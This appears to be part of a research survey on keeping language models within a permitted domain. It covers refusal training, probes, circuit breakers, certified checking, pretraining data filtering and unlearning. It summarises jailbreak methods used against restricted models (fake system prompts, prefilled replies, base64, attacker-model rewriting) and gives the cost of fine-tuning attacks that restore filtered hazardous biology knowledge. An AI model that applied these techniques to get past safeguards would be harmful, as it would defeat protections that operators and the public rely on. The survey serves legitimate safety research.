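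A model that has had this training often produces broken text instead of a polite refusal, because its later layers receive vectors that they never learned to use. When Yunis and colleagues asked one such model for a letter to its younger self, the reply began "words words TV" and kept repeating itself. They counted broken text as a rejection, along with any reply that had "cannot", "sorry" or a similar phrase in its first 30 characters. An airline using the model would want another program to detect the broken text and replace it with an apology.

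Circuit breakers keep a model from using some of its knowledge in the ordinary way, without removing that knowledge. In these experiments, Yunis and colleagues left the original parameters unchanged and trained small additional matrices alongside them, a common resource-saving method called LoRA. Anyone who removes the matrices recovers the original model.

### What the training achieved

In one experiment, Mistral 7B had to accept six kinds of language task and reject mathematics problems and function evaluation. The last column shows how often it rejected off-topic requests unlike any in its training.

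| Method | Quality of permitted answers (0 to 1) | Permitted requests wrongly rejected | Off-topic requests rejected, familiar kinds | Off-topic requests rejected, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | not applicable | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
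| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at its intended task, but it rejected new kinds of off-topic request less often than it had with the system prompt alone. It had apparently learned to reject little besides mathematics and function evaluation. Adding circuit breakers preserved the improvement on the intended task and raised the rejection rate for new kinds of request from 28% to 54%.

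Combining fine-tuning with circuit breakers had a less clear benefit when Yunis and colleagues swapped the permitted and forbidden tasks. The combination rejected 64% of new off-topic requests, compared with 52% for fine-tuning alone. But it also wrongly rejected 26% of permitted requests, compared with none for fine-tuning alone and 16% for circuit breakers alone. Results varied widely between tasks, so small differences in these averages mean little.

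Fine-tuning did badly here partly because the model had seen only two kinds of off-topic request. In another experiment, Yunis and colleagues varied the number of kinds of request but kept the total number of examples fixed. Circuit breakers did better when the examples were all alike, and fine-tuning did much better when they were varied. Probes did well throughout but also tended to reject permitted requests. Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, since most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

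The need to train on varied refusals makes the distinction between a whitelist and a blacklist less clear. The airline wants a whitelist, with the assistant accepting rebooking requests and rejecting everything else. But to train it, the airline has to collect examples of other requests and hope that the model generalises from them. Yunis and colleagues think that such examples are usually easy to collect, and they recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe. They found circuit breakers hard to tune, with results that changed sharply with the choice of layers or a few more training steps.

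A restriction can also be quite narrow. Researchers trained models, for instance, to summarise only news and reject requests for other summaries. All the methods that involved training worked fairly well when the training examples included similar tasks that the model should reject. An airline could probably use the same approach to train an assistant to change flights but not hotel bookings.

### Attacks on trained refusals

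Yunis and colleagues also attacked their restricted versions of Mistral 7B. They assumed that an attacker could write anything in the user's message but could not change the system prompt or the parameters. Some attacks added a false system prompt that permitted the forbidden task, or began with a legitimate exchange before making the forbidden request. Others ended the message with the start of a compliant reply, or wrote the request in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. In the most elaborate attack, a second language model rewrote the request repeatedly until it got an answer. They had the resources to try this on only ten requests per category.

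The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning held up poorly. Probes and circuit breakers were more robust, with or without fine-tuning first, but no method came close to stopping every attack. The Base64 attack got past all of them, but the replies were usually invalid code or a generic greeting.

To see why circuit breakers resisted attacks better, Yunis and colleagues compared the model's representations before and after training. Fine-tuning and preference optimisation had changed them mainly at the end of the request, while circuit breakers had changed them throughout. A change concentrated in the last few words is plausibly easier for an attacker to work around, but the comparison doesn't prove that this explains the result. The differences were also smaller for off-topic requests of a new kind.

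Delcourt, Baek and colleagues found a similar ranking in their Scoping LLMs project, which used two still smaller models, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They treated the science and technology questions in MMLU as on-topic and everything else as off-topic. Prompting and fine-tuning made only a modest difference. When a probe filtered the questions, the larger model's accuracy in the humanities fell from 67% to 0.6%, while its accuracy in science fell from 51% to 44%.

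The probe hurt the smaller model's performance much more. Its science score fell from 38% to 20%, which is worse than guessing among four options, because a rejected question counted as a wrong answer. Yunis and colleagues also had trouble with probes on small models. They suggest that small models pack information more tightly, which makes it harder for a simple probe to separate topics.

### A checker that knows only the domain

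All of these methods depend on how a model, or a probe reading its activations, responds to the user's message, so an attacker can keep trying new messages. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, design a check that ignores the message and prove a limit that holds for every prompt.

They use a capable general model, L, and a much smaller guide model, G, which they train from scratch on text from the permitted domain only. L reads the user's prompt x and drafts a reply y. The system then compares the probability that L gave to this reply with the probability that G gives to the same words without seeing the prompt. It sends the reply if

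log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k is a threshold that the operator chooses. Otherwise L drafts another reply. After T failed drafts the system gives up and abstains.

The rule accepts a reply if the guide gives it nearly as much probability per token as L does. The comparison is per token because small differences multiply over the length of a reply. A weak guide gives each token of even a good reply somewhat less probability than L does, so after a hundred tokens the gap in total probability is very large.

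The proof is short. A reply that fails the check never reaches the user. A reply that passes must satisfy L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), since this is just the rule rearranged. There are at most T drafts, so the probability that the whole system, M, sends that particular reply is

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so a long hostile prompt like those Wolf and colleagues used cannot raise the limit.

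### The bound in numbers

Emde and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the airline. Suppose there are two ten-token replies, one about changing a flight and the other about chemistry. L gives every token in both replies a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the flight reply and 0.01 in the chemistry reply. One draft is allowed and k is set to 2, so L's probability may be at most four times the guide's per token.

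| | Reply about flights | Reply about chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| L's probability divided by the guide's, per token | 2 | 10 |
| Result of the check | passes | fails |
| L's probability of writing the whole reply | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Upper bound for any prompt | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 95 trillion |

The limit for the flight reply is higher than L's own probability of writing it, so the limit doesn't block the reply. The chemistry reply fails the check, but an attacker might look for a prompt under which it passes. To lower the ratio to four, the prompt has to reduce L's probability of writing the reply from 0.1 per token to about 0.04. L then writes all ten tokens with a probability of 0.04 to the tenth power, or one in 95 trillion, so a prompt that gets the reply past the check also makes L extremely unlikely to write it.

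The limit depends a lot on k. At k = 5, L's probability may be up to 32 times the guide's per token, and the limit for the chemistry reply rises to about 1 in 90,000. At k = 7, the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer restricts the reply's probability.

Another weakness is that the formula limits the probability of one exact sequence of words, while the same chemistry can be worded in a great many ways. Adding up the limits for every forbidden ten-token reply gives about a million times the total probability that the guide assigns to those replies. The sum is informative only if it is below one, so the guide would have to keep that total below about one in a million. The multiplier grows exponentially with the length of the reply. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the sum in practice, so they certify a system against a finite set of forbidden replies and report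 the worst case among them.

### What certification costs

They tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computing news, and medical questions. In the medical test, L was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million and was trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden replies were answers to questions about other subjects, such as geography. In all three domains, when the threshold was set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted replies, 95% of the forbidden ones had a limit below one in ten billion.

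Emde and colleagues also measured how much of L's medical usefulness remained. They counted a benchmark question as correct only if L chose the right answer and the full reference answer passed the check. L scored 73.4% without any check. The score fell to 66.7% when the chance of each forbidden reply in the collection was limited to 1 in 100,000, and to 47.7% when the limit was 1 in 10 billion. They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and could tolerate about one forbidden reply a year should aim for a limit of roughly 1 in a billion, which is closer to the stricter limit, where L's score was lower.

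The guide is much worse than L at medical questions, so it could not do the job on its own. But it only has to tell medical text from other text, which takes much less skill. The design therefore gets the benefit of a narrowly trained model without relying on one for the answers.

Casper wanted the assistant to lack knowledge outside its task, but here the guide that checks its replies lacks that knowledge instead. L still has its knowledge of chemistry, and a clever prompt can still get it to draft an explanation. The guide has never learned text like that draft and gives it a very low probability, so the passenger doesn't see it. This protects the airline as long as every reply has to pass through the guide.

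Because the guide scores a reply without the prompt, it can accept an answer to an off-topic question. A tax adviser's guide would accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often one should shower, because it is also a sensible reply to a question about tax returns. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its replies. They also describe an attack in which the user asks L to begin with a string of characters that happens to make the guide assign a high probability to what follows. They think this attack is unlikely to produce a coherent and harmful answer, because the guide was not trained on such material and the attacker can't see its scores.

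### Published weights and conduct inside the topic

An airline that runs the model on its own servers can put a probe or a guide between the model and the passenger. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the probe or guide. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the downloaded model, but Qi and colleagues showed that a little further training can undo them. Yunis and colleagues did not test retraining, and their methods give no reason to expect much resistance to it. O'Brien and colleagues later combined circuit breakers with filtered pretraining data, so the model itself lacks some of the knowledge.

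Topic restrictions also do little to stop insults. A guide trained only on polite service transcripts would give swear words a low probability, so the check might block the crudest replies. But the check averages over the whole reply. In an insulting reply of 20 tokens, L might give 18 ordinary tokens twice the probability the guide does, and two rude tokens a hundred times the probability. The average base-2 logarithm of these ratios is about 1.6, below the threshold of 2 in the earlier example, so the reply would pass.

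A false statement about refunds is even harder to catch. Emde and colleagues expect that a guide will often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they say their method can probably silence a model but not align it.

Lei and colleagues mention the Air Canada case as an example of the liability a company risks when it loses control of its chatbot. The airline's chatbot, answering an on-topic question about fares, told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him. Lei and colleagues treat off-topic answers as a sign that such failures may follow, but their test does not measure whether the models that stray most also give the most bad advice on their own subject.

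## Experiments that filter a subject out of the training data

A developer can leave chemistry out of the underlying model's training data instead of guarding the chemistry knowledge inside the airline's assistant. Downloaded copies of the model then lack that knowledge too. But the developer has to choose what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, and has to train a new model to change that choice. The airline could not afford such training. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs, and their models were weaker than other open-weight models of similar size.

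### How a filter works

A filter begins with a classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, which scores how likely each document is to concern the unwanted subject. The developer picks a threshold, drops every document that scores above it, and usually adds other text to keep the total amount the same. The developer then trains a model from scratch on the result. To measure the filter's effect, researchers train a second model on the unfiltered text and compare the two.

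Any threshold lets some harmful text through and removes some harmless text. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 about dangerous chemistry. A strict filter removes 20,000 documents, including 9,800 of the dangerous ones. Its recall, the share of dangerous documents it catches, is 98%. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are dangerous, is 49%, so the model loses 10,200 harmless documents. A laxer filter removes 8,000 documents, of which 7,600 are dangerous. Precision rises to 95%, but 2,400 dangerous documents remain, twelve times as many as with the strict filter.

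Researchers often summarise a classifier by its F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The strict filter scores 0.65 and the lax one 0.84. F1 weights the two kinds of mistake equally, so a developer who worries much more about missed documents than lost ones may prefer the filter with the lower score.

A strict chemistry filter might well remove an airline's page on what passengers may not pack, because the page lists peroxides, acids and pesticides, while a lax filter might miss a forum post that describes a synthesis in slang.

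### Weapons knowledge at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried filtering information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers for finding this information. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model, given written rules about what to flag. A third flagged a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicted it much better than a second model did. They also tried a classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words, which needed very little compute, and a list of suspicious names.

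The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless half by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful half by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude with written rules did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

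Claude was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining collection, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small model. They also tried having Claude check the documents that the small model flagged. A model pretrained on text from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. The classifier that scored best on the synthetic test was part of the filter that performed worst, so a high F1 on synthetic documents is poor evidence that a filter will work.

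With the small model alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% relative reduction. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, and they count only the part of the score above that:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. If every answer came either from knowledge or from a random guess, the unfiltered model answered about 12 questions in every 100 from knowledge and the filtered model about 8. The unfiltered model scored only nine points above chance, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its score by more than that.

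Chen and colleagues found that filtering at the chosen threshold did not significantly reduce the models' ability to predict prose or computer code, or their scores on MMLU, including its chemistry and biology questions. Results in mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Overly strict thresholds did the most damage in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed text. Chen and colleagues did not settle whether further training, or examples in the prompt, could restore the lost knowledge.

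### A harsher filter for biology

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), removed far more text and attacked the resulting models much harder. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions.

Their filter starts with a list of technical terms that a Llama model extracted from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. A second check reduced the list to 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of them goes to a classifier, which determines whether to drop it. The word search takes almost no computing, and the whole procedure added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

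The list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", so a page explaining how vaccination works could easily contain two of the terms. On test documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones with a precision of 44% to 58%. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining collection. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the list and classifier together removed 0.94%. Based on the classifier's results, about eight in nine of the documents the list flagged, or some 30 million, were probably harmless. For the models they tested most, they still removed every document the list flagged from the main stage.

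O'Brien and colleagues revised the biology part of WMDP before using it to measure the effect of filtering, because someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on it. They removed 405 of the 1,273 questions, which three other language models had all answered correctly when shown only the possible answers. They also built a version in which the model reads only the question, without the list of four answers, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to each answer, with a correction for length.

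| Filter | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers scored the answers separately, but scored nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. By the measure that Chen and colleagues used, the word list removed all of the model's knowledge on the separately scored version of the exam and 42% on the multiple-choice version. Some of the remaining multiple-choice score may come from guessable questions that only one or two of the three screening models got right.

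Scores on the general benchmarks hardly changed. The rise to 57.9% comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps. O'Brien and colleagues also checked that the filtered models had not just seen too few exams. After further training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, the filtered and unfiltered models both gained about two points on the hazardous questions.

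### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters. A few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best alternatives.

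Harmless fine-tuning matters more to a business like the airline, which might train a model further on its own service transcripts. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning models on text from Wikipedia. Circuit breakers, which scramble a model's internal representation of a subject, quickly stopped working on a model trained on unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data gained no knowledge of the removed subject.

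They also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors in them, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. The models learned the true facts slightly more slowly under attack, but their exam scores often went up before any attack.

### Answering with the book open

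A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts, which a non-expert could answer only by reading the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Data filtering therefore fails Casper's strictest test, in which the user pastes in the relevant papers.

Circuit breakers worked better here. Models with both safeguards often failed to give the answer even when the prompt contained it. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book exam.

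O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. This is less reassuring if the user would struggle to understand the paper. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, because these companies could give a filtered model a library of sensitive material when a trusted biologist is using it and withhold the library from everyone else. An airline would have no reason to supply such a library, but passengers could still paste sensitive material into the chat.

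### Removing medicine word by word

Dropping whole documents discards useful text when only a small part is on the forbidden subject, such as one paragraph on malaria tablets in a travel guide. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because models small enough for them to train have too little knowledge of weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference. Medicine was the forget domain, the subject to be removed, and everything else, including biology, was the retain domain.

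The researchers tried two methods of filtering out medical words, such as "warfarin" in "She took warfarin and missed her flight." With loss masking, the model still reads the word but is not trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about medical words from reading them.

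Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can describe in words. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

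Experiments on models with 521 million parameters removed between 3% and 50% of the training tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced performance in medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance in biology less.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford describe the strength of a filter by its compute slowdown. They first measure a model's loss on medical papers, which is a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the text. Suppose a filtered model that took C units of computing to train reaches a loss of ℓ. They then use the results of their unfiltered models to work out how much computing, C₀, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same ℓ. The slowdown is

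C / C₀.

With token removal, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Researchers who want the best model for a given computing budget enlarge the model and its training text in proportion, so the computing grows roughly with the square of the model's size. A slowdown of 30 therefore reduces a model of 1.8 billion parameters to the level of one with about 330 million, and a slowdown of 7,000 reduces it to the level of one with about 22 million. The smallest model that Rathi and Radford describe training for the comparison had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending their trend line beyond the models they measured. The filter was clearly very effective,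 but the exact slowdown is uncertain.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much compute an attacker would need. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune a model that already knows English and biology well, which takes far less compute than pretraining one. Rathi and Radford measured this separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

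The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical entrance and licensing questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers at least tenfold when the models answered common health questions in their own words. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another gave a coherent warning that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A fluent model without medical knowledge may therefore give confident wrong answers, whereas an airline would want it to decline to answer.

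### Refusing in an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model trained without medical knowledge has trouble recognising medical questions. They trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model with medical tokens removed declined twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking declined health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

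Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model had an easy task, since it only had to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. It did worse at telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. So an airline assistant with medicine filtered out of its training data could probably learn to pass every medical question to a person. It would struggle to learn that it may discuss flying with a cold but not the dose of a sedative.

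### Bad labels and bigger models

Filtering depends heavily on the quality of the labels. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions and found that a small rise in the error rate made the filter much weaker. They could compensate by setting a strict threshold, which removes nearly all of the medicine and a good deal of everything else. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, although the models got somewhat worse at everything. These strict filters, which removed up to half of the tokens, are the closest that any of the four studies came to a whitelist. In all four, the researchers chose a subject to remove and kept the rest, so the studies provide little evidence about what would happen to a model that learned only English, timetables and fare rules.

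Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, meaning that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. Filtered models' medical loss still fell with size, but more slowly than that of unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses or from a handful of examples in the prompt.

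### Viral proteins

Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in these strings. It can help predict what a mutation will do, which is useful for designing medicines and might also be useful for making a virus more dangerous. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some have cited data filtering to justify doing so, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

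There were already reasons to doubt filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Black, Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) improved some of the model's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. A collaboration that included the data company Scale AI found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such models despite filtering. But nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to tell how much the filter had achieved.

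Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained both kinds. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

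Filtered models of every size got worse at filling in viral proteins, but their performance on other proteins barely changed. Maiwald and colleagues also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation that equals 1 when a model ranks the mutations perfectly. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters. They found no significant effect on this test below 650 million parameters.

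As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap grew mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations and 99% as much on other mutations.

The loss varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it, and the correlation for their proteins fell by 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so its performance had the most room to fall there. A developer who looked only at the average loss could conclude that the filter had protected against influenza, when it had hardly any effect there.

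Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at filling in viral proteins after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. They estimated that this would take 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79. Restoring the mutation predictions took less computing. The restored models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was small compared with what they regained.

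Training on data that the filter permits also restored some of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, and its average correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without such training. An unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed well ahead, so the filter still had some effect. Harmless data restored no ability in the earlier experiment, probably because that data was Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, whereas these measurements trained the model in the task it was then tested on.

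### Strong resistance that costs fifty dollars

O'Brien and colleagues call their models' resistance state-of-the-art, while Maiwald and colleagues say that filtering does not withstand an attack on a modest budget. The two attacks are similar in size. The computing figure below for the language model uses the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Both cost estimates come from Maiwald and colleagues.

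| | O'Brien and colleagues' language model | Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Tokens in pretraining | 550 billion | about 315 billion |
| Tokens in the attack | 305 million | about 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Computing for the attack | about 13 exaFLOPs | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Cost of the attack | about $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Reported outcome | resisted up to the end | recovered fully |

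Much of the disagreement comes from what each group compares filtering with. Ten thousand training steps is far more than the few hundred that undo most other safeguards, but anyone who seriously wanted a biological weapon would probably have much more than fifty dollars to spend. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra expense. Maiwald and colleagues also interpret the earlier result less favourably, as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance.

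Maiwald and colleagues also trained their protein models on roughly three to four times as many tokens of the missing material as O'Brien and colleagues used, and continued until the filtered model had caught up. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether another billion tokens would have restored their models too.

Access to data may matter more to an attacker than computing power. Public databases hold viral protein sequences sorted by virus, the same material that the filter removed, whereas hazardous knowledge in ordinary language is scattered and mixed with other text. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and exams, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect. This argument has some force, but the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker's main expense would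 be selecting them. An attacker could presumably use a language model for this, as O'Brien and colleagues did to label about 75,000 documents for their own filter.

It is also unclear how the cost of restoring filtered knowledge changes for larger models. In the protein study, the cost rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger would still cost less than $10,000, although it would need more expertise. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original number of training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more text, so the same number of recovery tokens is a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues used the same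 amount of text for every model size.

Most of this matters to the airline only if the airline gives outsiders the model's weights, because a passenger using a chat window cannot fine-tune the model. The open-book result is a bigger concern, because pasting in a document takes no money or skill.

### What the exams leave out

WMDP tests whether a model can pick the correct one of four answers to questions on topics such as how a virus spreads. It doesn't test planning, laboratory skill or the ability to work out why an experiment failed, all of which are also needed to make a weapon. A filtered model that scores near chance has probably lost many of the facts, but the open-book results suggest that it may still be good at troubleshooting once someone supplies them.

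Exam scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. If Claude followed its instructions, the false biology papers contained no correct answers, yet training on them often raised the score. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had become better at exploiting hints in the wording. In another attack, they interfered directly with a filtered model's activations, and its multiple-choice score rose but its score on separately judged answers did not. They suspect that this rise also came from exam technique.

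Exam scores don't distinguish between models that perform close to chance. Rathi and Radford's models scored near chance on one set of medical questions with either token or document filtering. When the same models wrote their own answers, token filtering worsened the answers far more than document filtering did. A developer who had seen only the exam scores might have chosen document filtering, the weaker method.

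The protein study doesn't use multiple-choice questions, but Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody has a benchmark for translating a change in correlation into a change in biological risk. A loss of 0.124 could make a model useless for designing a virus or make no practical difference.

The exams also test only knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts better than tendencies such as rudeness.

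## Experiments that delete knowledge from a model's weights

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, but an airline would most likely adopt an existing model that already contains knowledge of chemistry. Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, usually takes far less compute than pretraining, and developers can apply it to subjects that nobody had worried about when training began. Researchers first studied it for privacy, so that a company could delete one person's data without training a new model. Removing a whole subject is harder, because nobody can list every document that contributed to the model's knowledge of it.

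### How representation misdirection works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP exam and a method for lowering a model's score on it, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Later researchers have used RMU as a baseline.

RMU uses two copies of the model, one frozen as a reference and one that is trained. The method also needs a sample of text about the hazardous subject and a sample of ordinary text, but not the exam questions, because the loss of knowledge is supposed to spread from the sample to the whole subject. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u in the model's activation space and a length c.

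The training copy then reads passages of both kinds. Call its activations at a chosen layer h, and those of the frozen copy h₀. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of two penalties:

‖h − c·u‖² for hazardous text, plus α × ‖h − h₀‖² for ordinary text.

The first penalty pulls the activations for hazardous text towards a single meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and α sets the second penalty's weight relative to the first.

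Suppose the activations at that layer were two numbers, and the random target were (10, 0). A sentence about growing a virus gives (3, 4), for a penalty of 65, and a sentence about spreading it gives (1, 7), for a penalty of 130. Training moves both towards (10, 0). Once they are close, the later layers receive almost the same input for either topic, so the model has no basis for answering questions about the two differently. Circuit breakers do not train activations towards a common target.

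An earlier version of the method used a direction meant to represent ignorance. Li and colleagues found it by prompting the model to act as a novice in a hazardous subject, then as an expert, and subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. RMU uses a random direction instead.

RMU lowered scores on WMDP while largely preserving the model's general abilities, including in ordinary biology and computer science. Li and colleagues tried it on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They did not try it on chemistry, the subject that worries the airline, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

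A model can satisfy both penalties without removing the facts from its weights, by detecting hazardous text and scrambling its activations in response.

### A test for hidden knowledge

One of Casper's tests for hidden knowledge was to fine-tune a restricted model on a little related material and then examine it. A good score is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have retaught the facts. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, learning the dates of a hundred other events doesn't help anyone work out whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949.

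Their test has four steps:

1. Collect independent facts that the model knows and divide them into five parts.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five.
3. Fine-tune the resulting model on four of the parts.
4. Examine it on the fifth.

If a model fine-tuned on the first four parts then answers questions from the fifth correctly, the fine-tuning can't have taught it those answers, so they must already have been in the weights. The fine-tuning undoes a general suppression of such facts, which also restores the answers it didn't cover.

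Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the model's weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had begun in 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different.

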